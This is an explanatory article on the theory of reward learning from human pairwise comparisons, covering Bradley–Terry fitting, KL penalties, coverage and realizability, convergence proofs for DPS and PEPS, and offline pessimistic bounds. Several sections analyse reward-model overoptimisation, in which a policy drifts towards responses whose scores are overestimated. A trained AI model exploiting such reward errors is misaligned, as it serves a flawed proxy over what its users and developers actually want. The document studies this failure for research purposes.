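# Reward learning with few comparisons and a changing policy: what the convergence guarantees establish

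## What a reward-learning guarantee promises and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to behave as people want when nobody can write down what they want as a formula. People look at pairs of behaviours and pick the one they prefer from each pair. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from those picks to give any behaviour a numerical score. A second network, the policy, then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The policy may be an agent that plays a video game or a language model that answers questions.

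Theorists have proved that the reward model comes to match the judges' preferences if it gets enough comparisons. The proofs rest on conditions, several of which are hard to meet in an ordinary training run. Comparisons are scarce. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games, their contractors compared between several hundred and several thousand pairs of clips per task and saw less than 1% of what the agent did. Training on the reward model also changes the policy, which soon behaves in ways that no judge has compared.

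### The training loop

In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from that behaviour and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare, in which case the system drops the pair.
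3. The reward model trains on the answers, and its new parameters go back to the first process.

The policy determines which behaviours people compare, their answers shape the reward model, and the reward model shapes the policy. The comparisons therefore come from a population that changes during learning.

With language models, the steps more often run one after another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual order. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They sample two responses to each prompt from this model, have people label the pairs, and fit a reward model to the labels. Then they train the policy against that reward model without collecting new labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi,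 2025) studies an intermediate approach, in which developers repeat the whole sequence several times and the latest policy generates the responses to be compared in each round.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison carries no number, only a choice. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability of preferring A to B to be the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

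P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give 0.5, a reward difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. When clips are compared instead of single responses, r is the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, it gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is then −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the judge picks A, and about 1.31 if the judge picks B. If judges do pick A 73% of the time, the average loss is about 0.58. A model that put the gap at 2 would average 0.66, because its higher loss when judges pick B outweighs its lower loss when they pick A. A model with no gap would average 0.69. The average loss is lowest at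 the true gap, and every convergence theorem for this loss builds on that fact.

Only differences matter here. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability, so the comparisons fix the rewards only up to a constant.

### When the policy moves away from the data

As the policy trains, it produces behaviours unlike those the judges compared. This distribution shift leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people would see stalls or falls.

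The common defence is a KL penalty. During training the policy receives the reward model's score minus a charge for moving away from its starting point, which is usually the model that wrote the compared responses:

score − β × log(probability under the new policy / probability under the old one)

If β is 0.1 and the new policy makes a response ten times as likely as the old policy did, the log ratio is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23 points. The average of this log ratio over the new policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was already accurate, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

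To observe overoptimisation, an experimenter has to know the true reward, and nobody knows it when the judges are human. The gold reward model set-up, which Ackermann and colleagues credit to Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, replaces the human judges with a large "gold" reward model that labels all the pairs. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy. The experimenter can then score the policy with the gold model at any point and see the gold and proxy scores diverge.

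Training systems may also keep two stores of past data, which are easy to confuse. The label buffer holds the comparisons used to train the reward model. In their Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 labels so that new labels, which may come from a shifted distribution, would still carry enough weight once the total grew large. Wolf and colleagues describe three options for repeated rounds: train on the newest round alone, pool all rounds, or draw a sample from each so that the total stays the same size. The experience replay buffer holds the past states and actions from which the policy learns, and contains no human judgements. The reward model supplies a score for each entry, so the old scores become outdated when the reward model changes.

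A capped label buffer limits the number of comparisons in use, however many the judges supply, so a theorem about what happens as that number goes to infinity does not apply to it. A replay buffer changes which behaviours the reward model has to score correctly, because the policy learns from both its current and its past behaviour.

### Consistency and finite-sample bounds

An estimate is consistent if the probability that it falls within any chosen distance of the true value approaches one as the data grow without limit. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not bound the error after 5,000 comparisons. A consistent method could need five billion comparisons to produce a useful estimate.

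*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what the fitted model converges to with unlimited data. If some reward function in the model class reproduces the judges' preferences, the fitted model gives the true preference probability for essentially every pair included in the comparisons. The theorem does not cover pairs outside the data. If no reward function in the class fits the judges, training still converges, but to the best fit on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

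A finite-sample bound has a number of comparisons in it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give one for a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant. Take 50 features, 5,000 comparisons and a 5% chance of failure. The square root comes to about 0.10. With 20,000 comparisons it comes to about 0.05, so halving the error takes four times the labels. This is a much more useful kind of statement than consistency, but there are two catches. C can be large. And the formula measures error only along the directions in which the compared responses differed from each other, so a feature on which they never differed drops out of the account altogether.

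### The four conditions

Most of the proofs assume that the comparisons are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Zhu and colleagues draw prompts from a fixed distribution and responses from another that depends only on the prompt. The loop above violates this assumption because the clips come from a policy that keeps changing, and because Christiano and colleagues favour pairs on which several reward models disagree, so earlier labels influence which pairs come next. Theorists can drop the assumption if they accept other restrictions. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove an asymptotic guarantee for an agent that chooses its own comparisons as it learns, but their agent keeps every comparison it has collected, and its environment has finitely many states and actions.

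Coverage is the requirement that the comparisons represent the behaviours the reward model will later score. Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D, thousands of times each, but never compare across the two pairs. The reward gap within each pair is then known precisely. But adding the same number to the rewards of both C and D changes no predicted choice within either pair, so nobody can tell from these comparisons whether C is better than A. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well the comparisons link the responses, which they call connectivity, and their bound on the error grows as connectivity falls.

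*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) also measures how far the policy has moved, using a coverage coefficient. The coefficient equals 1 when the policy and its prompts match the reward model's training data, and it rises as they diverge. Multiplying it by the reward model's typical error on that data gives an upper limit on the gap between the policy's apparent and true performance. The coefficient can rise sharply when a response that was rare in the data becomes common under the new policy.

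Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model's samples technically cover every possible response, because the model gives each one a probability above zero. But a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear among 5,000 comparisons, so coverage can still fail in practice.

Realizability means that the true reward is among the functions the reward model can represent. Theorists assume it because the mathematics is much harder without it. It is doubtful for real judges, and Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human reward is generally not a function the model can represent. For example, the Atari reward model of Christiano and colleagues receives four frames at a time. If a judge cared about something that happened ten frames earlier and left no trace on the screen, no setting of the network's weights would reproduce that judge's reward.

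The last condition is that judges choose in the way the preference model assumes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Bradley–Terry requires that their preferences be transitive and determined by a single number, that the probabilities depend only on the difference in that number, and that no judge's habits link one answer to another. People often violate these requirements. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scalar reward can capture their preferences, whatever the network's size, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes. People also make mistakes on easy comparisons, which should almost never happen under Bradley–Terry. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 from the earlier example to 0.71 and caps every probability at 0.95.

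How the pairs were produced can matter too. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry fits whenever the preferred and rejected responses arise independently of each other given the prompt. They suggest doubting the model when, for instance, someone made the good response by editing the bad one. Not all the theorems use the logistic curve, either. Novoseller and colleagues assume that the preference probability rises linearly with the difference in reward, so strictly their guarantee doesn't cover a judge who follows the logistic curve.

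Experiments with a gold reward model are an easy test of this last condition. The gold model has a single scalar reward, so its underlying preferences cannot be cyclic, and there are no annotators whose habits could affect the labels. These experiments do test the effects of few labels, a changing policy and a proxy too small to reproduce the gold model.

Having few comparisons mainly makes it harder to cover the relevant behaviours. A changing policy breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution and reduces whatever coverage the data had. Neither has much effect on whether the true reward is realizable, meaning that the model class contains it, but the effect of a changing policy depends on whether it is. If the true reward is in the class and the data cover the relevant behaviours, it is the best fit for both the old and new policies' behaviour, and with enough data it hardly matters which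 policy's behaviour the judges compared. Otherwise, if the true reward is outside the class, the best fit depends on the data, and the reward that best fits the old policy's behaviour is generally not the one that best fits the new policy's. Ackermann and colleagues use this to prove that the standard procedure is inconsistent.

A bigger network makes the realizability assumption more plausible, but it weakens the guarantee when labels are scarce. The finite-sample bounds contain a term that, for a fixed number of comparisons, grows with the richness of the model class.

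### Three kinds of error

A reward model can therefore be wrong for three reasons. In an invented example, judges compare short summaries of news articles, and the policy drifts towards long ones as it trains.

Sampling error comes from having too few comparisons, and more labels of the same kind will reduce it. If judges prefer one kind of summary to another 73% of the time, an estimate from 20 such comparisons is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and an estimate from 2,000 is off by about 1.

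Distribution error occurs when the comparisons don't represent the outputs the reward model has to score. For example, a model trained mostly on short summaries has to extrapolate to score long ones. More labels of the same kind will eventually correct those scores, though perhaps very slowly, if long summaries sometimes appear in the data and the model class contains the true reward. If the data has no long summaries, even ten million more labels on short ones may not improve the scores for long ones. The remedy is to compare long summaries or give more weight to the existing comparisons that most resemble them.

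Misspecification error occurs when the model class does not contain the true reward. Suppose the judges mark down any summary that contradicts its article, but the reward model receives only the summary. It may learn that certain phrases tend to go with contradictions, but it cannot learn to detect the contradictions themselves, however many labels it is trained on.

Development teams usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. This detects sampling error well but misses distribution error completely, because the held-back pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so the measured accuracy stays the same however far the policy has since moved. Misspecification shows up, if at all, as accuracy that stops improving short of 100%, but noisy judges cause the same plateau even when the reward model is good.

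## Convergence proofs for preference-based reinforcement learning

Novoseller and colleagues' convergence theorem does not assume a fixed distribution of comparisons. Their agent, Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), uses every answer so far to choose the next comparison, and it still finds the best policy in the limit.

Its environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps (the horizon). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. At the start, the agent knows neither the rewards nor the dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action).

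### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Each combination of a state and an action has its own reward, and a trajectory's reward is the sum over its steps. The agent can therefore describe a trajectory by a list x of how often each of the S × A combinations occurred. If r is the list of rewards, the judge prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability

½ + r · (x₂ − x₁)

The dot means multiplying each difference in counts by the matching reward and adding the products. The rewards are scaled so that the answer stays between 0 and 1.

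DPS maintains a probability distribution over the dynamics and another over the rewards. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent draws one full set of dynamics and rewards from its distributions and computes the best policy for that imagined environment.
2. It makes a fresh draw and computes a second policy in the same way.
3. It runs each policy for one episode, and the judge picks the better trajectory.
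4. It updates the dynamics from the transitions it saw, and the rewards from the judge's answer by Bayesian linear regression.

While the agent is uncertain, its draws differ widely and the two policies try different things. As it learns, the draws come to agree.

The theorem is about regret, the reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start, added up over both policies in every round. With probability 1 − δ, where δ is a failure rate set in advance, the chance that each sampled policy is the best one approaches 1, and the expected regret over T steps achieves an asymptotic rate of

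S × √(2 × A × T × log A)

The expectation averages over the environments that the agent considered possible at the start. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero. For RiverSwim, a test environment with six states and two actions, the formula comes to about 10√T, but the rate is only asymptotic.

The regret guarantee is only asymptotic, partly because the agent learns the dynamics gradually. Novoseller and colleagues first bound the regret of one policy when its rival is drawn from a fixed distribution, and they note that this bound would hold for any finite T if the agent knew the dynamics beforehand. The full theorem also requires the rival policy to converge, which again happens only in the limit.

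### Why the reward estimates converge

The first part of the proof shows that the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. If it stopped visiting a pair, it would learn nothing more about that pair's reward, so its uncertainty about the reward would stay above some minimum. It would eventually sample a reward so large that the best policy in the sampled environment would be to visit the pair as often as possible. The agent would then visit the pair again, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped. Because the agent visits every reachable pair infinitely often, its estimated dynamics converge to the true ones.

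This step only requires the probability of such a draw to stay above some positive bound, which can be tiny. The proof obtains this bound by multiplying one probability for each of the other state-action combinations. If each of those probabilities were one half, an environment with ten states and five actions would give a bound of 2⁻⁴⁹, or about one in 560 trillion. Real runs may do far better, but a proof that allows such a small bound cannot give a useful estimate of the waiting time.

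The second part deals with the rewards. A comparison is informative only about the ways in which its two trajectories differ. Take a direction v in the space of rewards, such as "the reward for going left minus the reward for going right". The information the agent has gathered about v is

m(v) = λ + the sum over all comparisons of (v · (x₂ − x₁))²

where λ is a small positive constant. In the direction the agent knows least about, the spread of its sampled rewards is β/√m(v), and β grows only very slowly with the number of comparisons. The estimates therefore converge if m(v) keeps growing even in that direction.

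The quantity m(v) keeps growing for as long as the agent is unsure whether left or right is better. During that time, each pair of draws has a fixed chance that the first strongly favours left and the second strongly favours right. One policy then goes left and the other goes right, so their trajectories differ along v, and the judge's answer adds to m(v) and reduces the uncertainty.

The reward estimate never improves in some directions, and the proof sets these aside. One is a constant added to the reward at every step, which comparisons cannot determine because both trajectories have H steps and so gain the same amount. Similarly, if the dynamics make every policy visit a certain state equally often on average, the reward for being there cannot affect which policy is best. Not knowing the reward in these directions does no harm while the environment stays the same, but one of them could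 start to matter if the dynamics changed.

### What a neural reward model lacks

The argument relies on four things that most deep-learning systems don't have.

- The environment has few states and actions. The largest one in the tests, a version of the Mountain Car problem, had 100 states and three actions. Atari screens and partly written answers come in far too many varieties for an agent to visit each of them even once.
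- Rewards are linear in the visit counts. Any reward that adds up over steps has this form, so realizability comes free with that assumption, and the regression yields an exact distribution over rewards. A neural network offers neither. Training several networks and looking at where they disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, is a rough substitute for that distribution.
- The agent keeps all its comparisons. With a buffer capped at 3,000 labels, the sum in m(v) has at most 3,000 terms, and none can exceed (2H)² when v has length one. So m(v) cannot grow without limit, the spread cannot shrink to zero, and this part of the proof fails outright.
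- Exploration never stops. A policy that climbs the score of a single reward model has no guaranteed minimum chance of trying what that model scores badly. The KL penalty in language-model training works against exploration too.

Only the discarded labels are easy to put right.

In experiments, DPS worked well even when the proof's assumptions did not hold. Novoseller and colleagues ran it 100 times per setting in three simulated environments, with simulated judges that followed either the linear rule or a logistic curve. It clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to an agent that could see the true rewards. DPS often did best when Gaussian processes replaced the linear regression, although they had no complete proof for this more flexible model. The environments were tiny, so these results are weak evidence about neural networks.

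### The objection about long horizons

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, name DPS as the only prior method with a proven guarantee. They object that its rate rests on the asymptotic convergence of the reward and dynamics estimates, "whose complexity could be exponential in the time horizon". The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives this as the main limitation of DPS.

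The regret rate has no separate term for H, so the concern is how long the agent must learn before the rate describes its behaviour. An environment might give a reward only after one exact sequence of 20 choices between two actions. There are about a million such sequences, and each extra step doubles the number. An agent exploring more or less at random would need a very long time to find the right one.

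Xu and colleagues assert the exponential waiting time without deriving it, and there is some reason to doubt it. When an agent sees numerical rewards, posterior sampling has a finite-time regret bound that grows only in proportion to H√T, up to a logarithmic factor. So sampling an environment and acting on it doesn't by itself lead to exponential waiting. The exponential waiting time is best read as a possibility that the DPS proof doesn't rule out.

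### A bound with a number of comparisons in it

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by not estimating rewards. Their basic algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. To compare two of the A actions available at a state, it tries each one, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and has a judge compare the two trajectories. A dueling bandit algorithm, a standard method for finding the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons, decides which actions to compare and when to stop. The winning action becomes the policy's choice at that state, and the algorithm moves back one step. If each choice lowers expected reward by at most ε/H, the whole policy falls short of the best by at most ε.

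This version needs a simulator that can start from any state. The main algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), has no such simulator, so it must learn to reach each state. It sets a reward of 1 for reaching the target state and 0 for everything else, and trains an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on that reward. Once it reaches the state, PEPS runs the same contest. It can fail at states that no policy reaches with a probability of at least ε/(2S), because together they contribute at most ε/2 to the loss.

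With probability at least 1 − δ, PEPS finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of comparisons of order

H² × S × A × log(S/δ) / ε²

As before, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. The expected reward of the best policy lies between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of that range.

For 20 states, four actions, five steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 25 × 20 × 4 × 5.99 / 0.01, or about 1.2 million comparisons. The matching formula for steps in the environment gives more than a trillion. Both formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the requirements scale but don't predict how many labels a project would need. One omitted constant measures how strongly the judge's answers depend on the difference in value between two policies. A value of 0.25 would multiply the number of comparisons by 16.

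The number of comparisons grows modestly with the horizon H, quadrupling when H doubles. Xu and colleagues give a lower bound of order S × A / ε², which is 8,000 in the example, so their result is within a factor of H² of the best possible, up to logarithms and constants. A second version of PEPS uses more comparisons, about 9 million here, to reduce the number of steps when ε is very small. At the example's values it saves almost no steps, because a term shared by both versions accounts for nearly all of the total.

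Their experiments used far less data. In a random environment with 20 states and five steps, they allowed at most eight episodes per state, or 160 in total. PEPS still beat DPS by more than two standard deviations. The comparison is limited because DPS is designed to lose little reward while it learns, and these tests scored only the final policy. The version of PEPS they ran also differed slightly from the one in the theorem, because it used a simpler exploration method and compared trajectories from whatever state it reached.

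Like DPS, PEPS needs a state space small enough to store in a table. It never fits a reward model, so its guarantee covers only the policy, not the accuracy of a learned reward.

### How a consistent judge can produce a cycle

The bound rests on an assumption about policies: if one policy is better than another, its trajectories must win more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected reward. This sounds harmless, but Xu and colleagues prove that it can fail even when the judge never makes a mistake. Their example has three policies, here called X, Y and Z, whose trajectories earn these totals:

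| Policy | Reward of a trajectory | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (20% of the time) or 0.01 (80%) | 0.208 |
| Y | always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.5 (60% of the time) or 0 (40%) | 0.3 |

The judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward. Y beats X 80% of the time, because X usually earns only 0.01. Z beats Y 60% of the time. But X beats Z 52% of the time, because it wins whenever it earns 1 and also when it earns 0.01 and Z earns nothing. Every policy loses to one of the others, so the comparisons don't identify a best policy.

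The preference cycles in the previous section came from people who contradict themselves. This judge ranks all trajectories in one consistent order, and the cycle comes from randomness in each policy's results.

Z has the highest expected reward, but this cannot be inferred from the judge's answers. If Z's better outcome were worth 0.05 instead of 0.5, the five possible rewards would stay in the same order and the judge would give the same answers, but Z's expected reward would drop to 0.03 and X would be the best policy. Ten million more comparisons would only make the estimates of the 80%, 60% and 52% more precise. A reward model fitted to these answers could rank every trajectory correctly and still have arbitrary gaps between its scores, and the choice between X and Z depends on those gaps.

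Noise in the answers can supply the missing information, because a judge who errs more often on close calls than on clear ones gives answers whose frequencies reflect the size of the gap. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry curve with these rewards, Z beats X about 52% of the time, X beats Y about 54% and Z beats Y about 57%, which is the correct order. Multiplying every reward by 1,000, however, makes the judge almost infallible under the same curve, and the cycle returns. The Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't guarantee that the better policy wins more contests. The linear rule behind DPS does guarantee this, because the chance of winning then depends only on the difference in expected reward. The problem also disappears when the dynamics are deterministic and each policy always produces the same trajectory.

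### Later rates

Later work replaced the asymptotic regret rate with finite-time ones. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume a logistic judge and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features of the whole trajectory. The reward need not add up step by step, so a judge may care about how an episode ends in light of how it began. When the dynamics are unknown, their regret over T episodes is of order

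(√d + H² + S) × √(d × T) + √(S × A × T × H)

apart from logarithms. With the earlier environment and ten features, this comes to about 172√T. The average loss per episode would fall below 0.1 after roughly 3 million episodes, again with constants omitted. The horizon enters as a power and not as an exponent, so learning from trajectory comparisons does not in general take exponential time. This is a different algorithm, however, and its rate doesn't settle how long DPS takes.

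The logistic curve also makes large reward gaps hard to estimate, because the judge nearly always gives the same answer when one trajectory is much better than the other. Theorists measure this difficulty by κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve over the possible reward differences. It is 4 if the differences are all close to zero, but about 150 if they go up to 5. In the analysis by Pacchiano and colleagues, κ multiplies the agent's uncertainty about the weights, although it does not appear in the headline rate.

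*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two ways of reducing the effect of κ on regret. Chen and colleagues (2022) removed κ by assuming a linear judge, obtaining a regret rate of d√(HT). Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, reached d³√(κT) by adding randomness to the agent's estimates. If κ is 150, its square root is only about 12, but the d³ factor is large when the reward has many features. Wu and Sun's algorithms also limit the number of comparisons, which matters when labels are scarce.

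*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) covers several judges whose preferences deviate from the true reward by a limited total amount. Its upper and lower bounds on regret scale the same way with the number of episodes, the number of judges and the total deviation, so a better algorithm could improve only the other factors in the upper bound.

The rates that depend on d assume that the right features are known in advance, but a neural reward model has to learn its features from the same few thousand comparisons. Nearly all the later rates also assume that the agent gathers its own comparisons from the start. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) is an exception, with a bound for an agent that begins with comparisons collected in advance.

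## Error bounds for a fixed preference dataset

Language-model developers usually collect all their comparisons before they train the policy, which theorists call the offline setting. An agent such as DPS can try whatever it is still unsure about, but an offline learner has only the pairs in its dataset, so the quality of the final policy depends heavily on which pairs those are.

### The error in a linear reward model

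Zhu and colleagues use a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of d known features. These features could be the numbers that a pre-trained language model computes just before its last layer. They fit the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss, but limit the overall size of the weights to at most B so that no reward can become infinite.

For each comparison, let x be the difference between the two responses' features, and let e be the error in the fitted weights. Then e · x is the error in the predicted reward gap for that pair. With probability at least 1 − δ,

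√(average of (e · x)² over the dataset) ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

This is the finite-sample bound from the first section, with κ written separately from the constant. When reward differences go up to 5, κ rises from 4 to 150, and the same guarantee needs about 1,400 times as many labels.

The left-hand side is the typical error on the pairs that judges compared, but the policy needs scores for other responses too. Suppose a response differs from some familiar reference response by z in its features. The error in the predicted gap between them is at most the bound above multiplied by a coverage term

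√(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, is the average of x xᵀ over the dataset. Take the simple case where z involves one feature, unrelated to the others, and the compared responses differed by 1 on that feature in a share p of the pairs and not at all in the rest. The coverage term for a difference of 1 is then 1/√p. It is 1 if every pair differed on the feature, 10 if one in a hundred did and 100 if one in ten thousand did.

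If no pair differed on the feature, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues make it invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, but the resulting limit on the error never falls below a constant times B. Since B was already the limit on the weights before the data were used, the data add no information about that feature.

The guarantee is weaker when the reward is not linear in the model's parameters, as with neural networks. The error bound then has an extra term that depends on the reward's curvature with respect to those parameters and doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows. Zhu and colleagues leave removing this term as an open problem.

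For InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022, annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that a reward estimate fitted to such pairs converges, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more accurate once the dataset is large. In their simulations with four and nine responses per ranking, the whole-ranking estimate had the smaller error, by a wider margin with nine.

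### Greedy and pessimistic policies

A greedy policy picks whatever response the fitted model scores highest. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can fail at every sample size, even though the fitted weights satisfy the error bound. Their example has one prompt and four responses:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
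| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Judges compare responses 1 and 2 n − 1 times and responses 2 and 3 once. Response 2's reward is one point lower than response 3's, but under Bradley–Terry, judges still prefer response 2 27% of the time. When they do, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the greedy policy picks response 1 or 2, whose reward is at least one point lower than response 4's. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would not help, because both have the same value for the first feature. By the theorem, the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n, and in this example it is about 0.27.

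A pessimistic policy avoids this by scoring each option by the lowest reward compatible with the error bound, which is the fitted reward minus the bound times the coverage term. With response 3 as the reference, responses 1 and 2 differ from it on the first feature, which only one comparison informs, so their penalty does not shrink as n grows. Response 4 differs from it only on the second feature, which nearly every comparison informs, so its penalty falls in proportion to 1/√n. This happens even though no judge compared response 4, because in a linear model the data have to cover a response's features, not the response itself.

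The general theorem limits the pessimistic policy's loss to a constant times the error bound times the coverage term for the best policy. This limit does not depend on any other policy's coverage. With high probability, every policy's pessimistic score is no higher than its true value. The chosen policy is therefore worth at least its pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the best policy's because the algorithm picks the maximum. So the loss is at most the amount by which the best policy's pessimistic score understates its true value. A greedy policy lacks this guarantee and needs good coverage of every policy that an error could make it choose.

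In simulations of the four-response example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the fitted weights converged on the compared pairs, but the greedy policy still performed poorly. The pessimistic policy's loss approached zero.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Among problems where the coverage term for the best policy is at most Λ, every method has some problem on which it loses at least

C × Λ × √(d/n)

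The proof uses a set of prompts with three possible responses each, one of which appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons. A small change in that response's reward determines whether it is the best, and with so few comparisons no method can reliably detect the change. No algorithm can therefore remove the dependence on coverage in this setting, and the pessimistic policy's loss scales with Λ, d and n in the same way as this lower bound.

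*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives worst-case bounds of this kind for RLHF with a separate reward model and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. With linear rewards and a matching class of policies, how the two methods compare depends on the number of labels, the number of parameters in the reward and policy classes, and the strength of the KL penalty.

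### A rare response in 10,000 pairs

For example, suppose a language model writes both responses in each of 10,000 pairs, all for the same prompt. A response with probability 0.001 would appear in about 20 pairs. If judges are equally likely to choose it or the alternative, and the alternatives' rewards are already known, the standard error of its estimated reward is 1/√(20 × ½ × ½), or about 0.45.

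When a policy is trained on these scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best possible policy multiplies each response's old probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates the rare response by one standard error, that response's probability is multiplied by about 90 before rescaling and rises from 0.1% to about 8%. An overestimate of two standard errors raises it to about 89%.

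A held-out test on responses from the old model would have revealed little of this error. If the error is 0.9 on this response and zero on the others, the root-mean-square error is about 0.03 on the old model's responses and about 0.85 on the new policy's.

Training also favours the rare responses whose rewards are most overestimated. Among 100 responses like this one, the largest overestimate is typically about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.1 points. Even if all 100 were half a point worse than the common responses, the most overestimated one would usually have a higher estimated reward than the common ones.

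A response with probability 0.00001 has an 82% chance of never appearing in the 20,000 samples, in which case its score is pure extrapolation. With the same β, overestimating that score by about 1.15 points is enough to make the response half of the policy's output. If the response does appear, it probably appears once, and having only a single comparison causes a different problem.

### One comparison, many passes

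In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace both overfitting and overoptimisation to uneven comparison counts. Their example has three options with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the loss on that comparison keeps falling as option 3's score rises, without reaching a minimum at any finite score. Without a limit on the rewards, the fitted model therefore puts option 3 infinitely far ahead, and a policy trained on that model chooses option 3, whose true reward is 0.

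This doesn't contradict consistency, which assumes a fixed distribution of comparisons. The failure theorem lets the distribution depend on n, so that on average one of the n pairs compares options 1 and 3. There is then about a 37% chance that they are compared exactly once and a 27% chance that the judge's answer is misleading. So for every n above 500, there is a problem on which the error is arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 9%. Enough comparisons make a large error unlikely on any given problem, but no single sample size does this for all problems.

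Repeated passes over the data make this worse. The InstructGPT developers had found that a reward model's loss on held-out data could get worse after one pass. In the simplified setting, one training step from equal scores gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 has a net score of about 460 and option 3 has at most 1, so option 1 ranks first regardless of the result of the single comparison. With more passes, the thousand comparisons settle at a score gap of about 1, where the wins and losses balance. The single comparison has no opposing result, so further passes keep moving option 3's score up if it won or down if it lost.

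Stopping early can also rank a worse option above a better one. An option that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons gets a net score (wins minus losses) of 200, while one that won 45 of 50 gets only 40, although the second is probably better.

Iterative Data Smoothing is meant to allow many passes without this problem. After each pass, the algorithm moves every label part of the way towards the model's prediction. In the neural-network experiments it moved labels 70% of the way, so a label of 1 on a pair where the model predicted 0.6 became 0.72. The model should learn the right answer for frequently compared pairs before their labels change much, while the labels of rarely compared pairs move towards "no preference" before the model has learned anything from them.

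Zhu and colleagues claim that the model's predictions for a frequently compared pair get close to the judges' actual choice frequencies if training stops in time, but that all the rewards become equal if it never stops. The mathematical support for this claim is weak because the equations they analyse don't match the algorithm they print. If the model gives option 1 a 70% chance of beating option 2, the printed rule moves all the labels for that pair towards 0.7, whereas the equations move the labels from comparisons that option 1 lost towards 0.3.

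This hardly affects the claim about stopping in time, because the labels have barely moved by then, but it undermines the claim about the long run. Under the printed rule, updates stop once every label equals the model's prediction, which can happen with any set of rewards. For one pair considered alone, the printed rule with small steps gives the same result as ordinary fitting with a penalty on the squared reward gap. This standard penalty shrinks a gap based on one comparison far more than a gap based on a thousand. So the method may well work, but for a simpler reason than the one in the paper.

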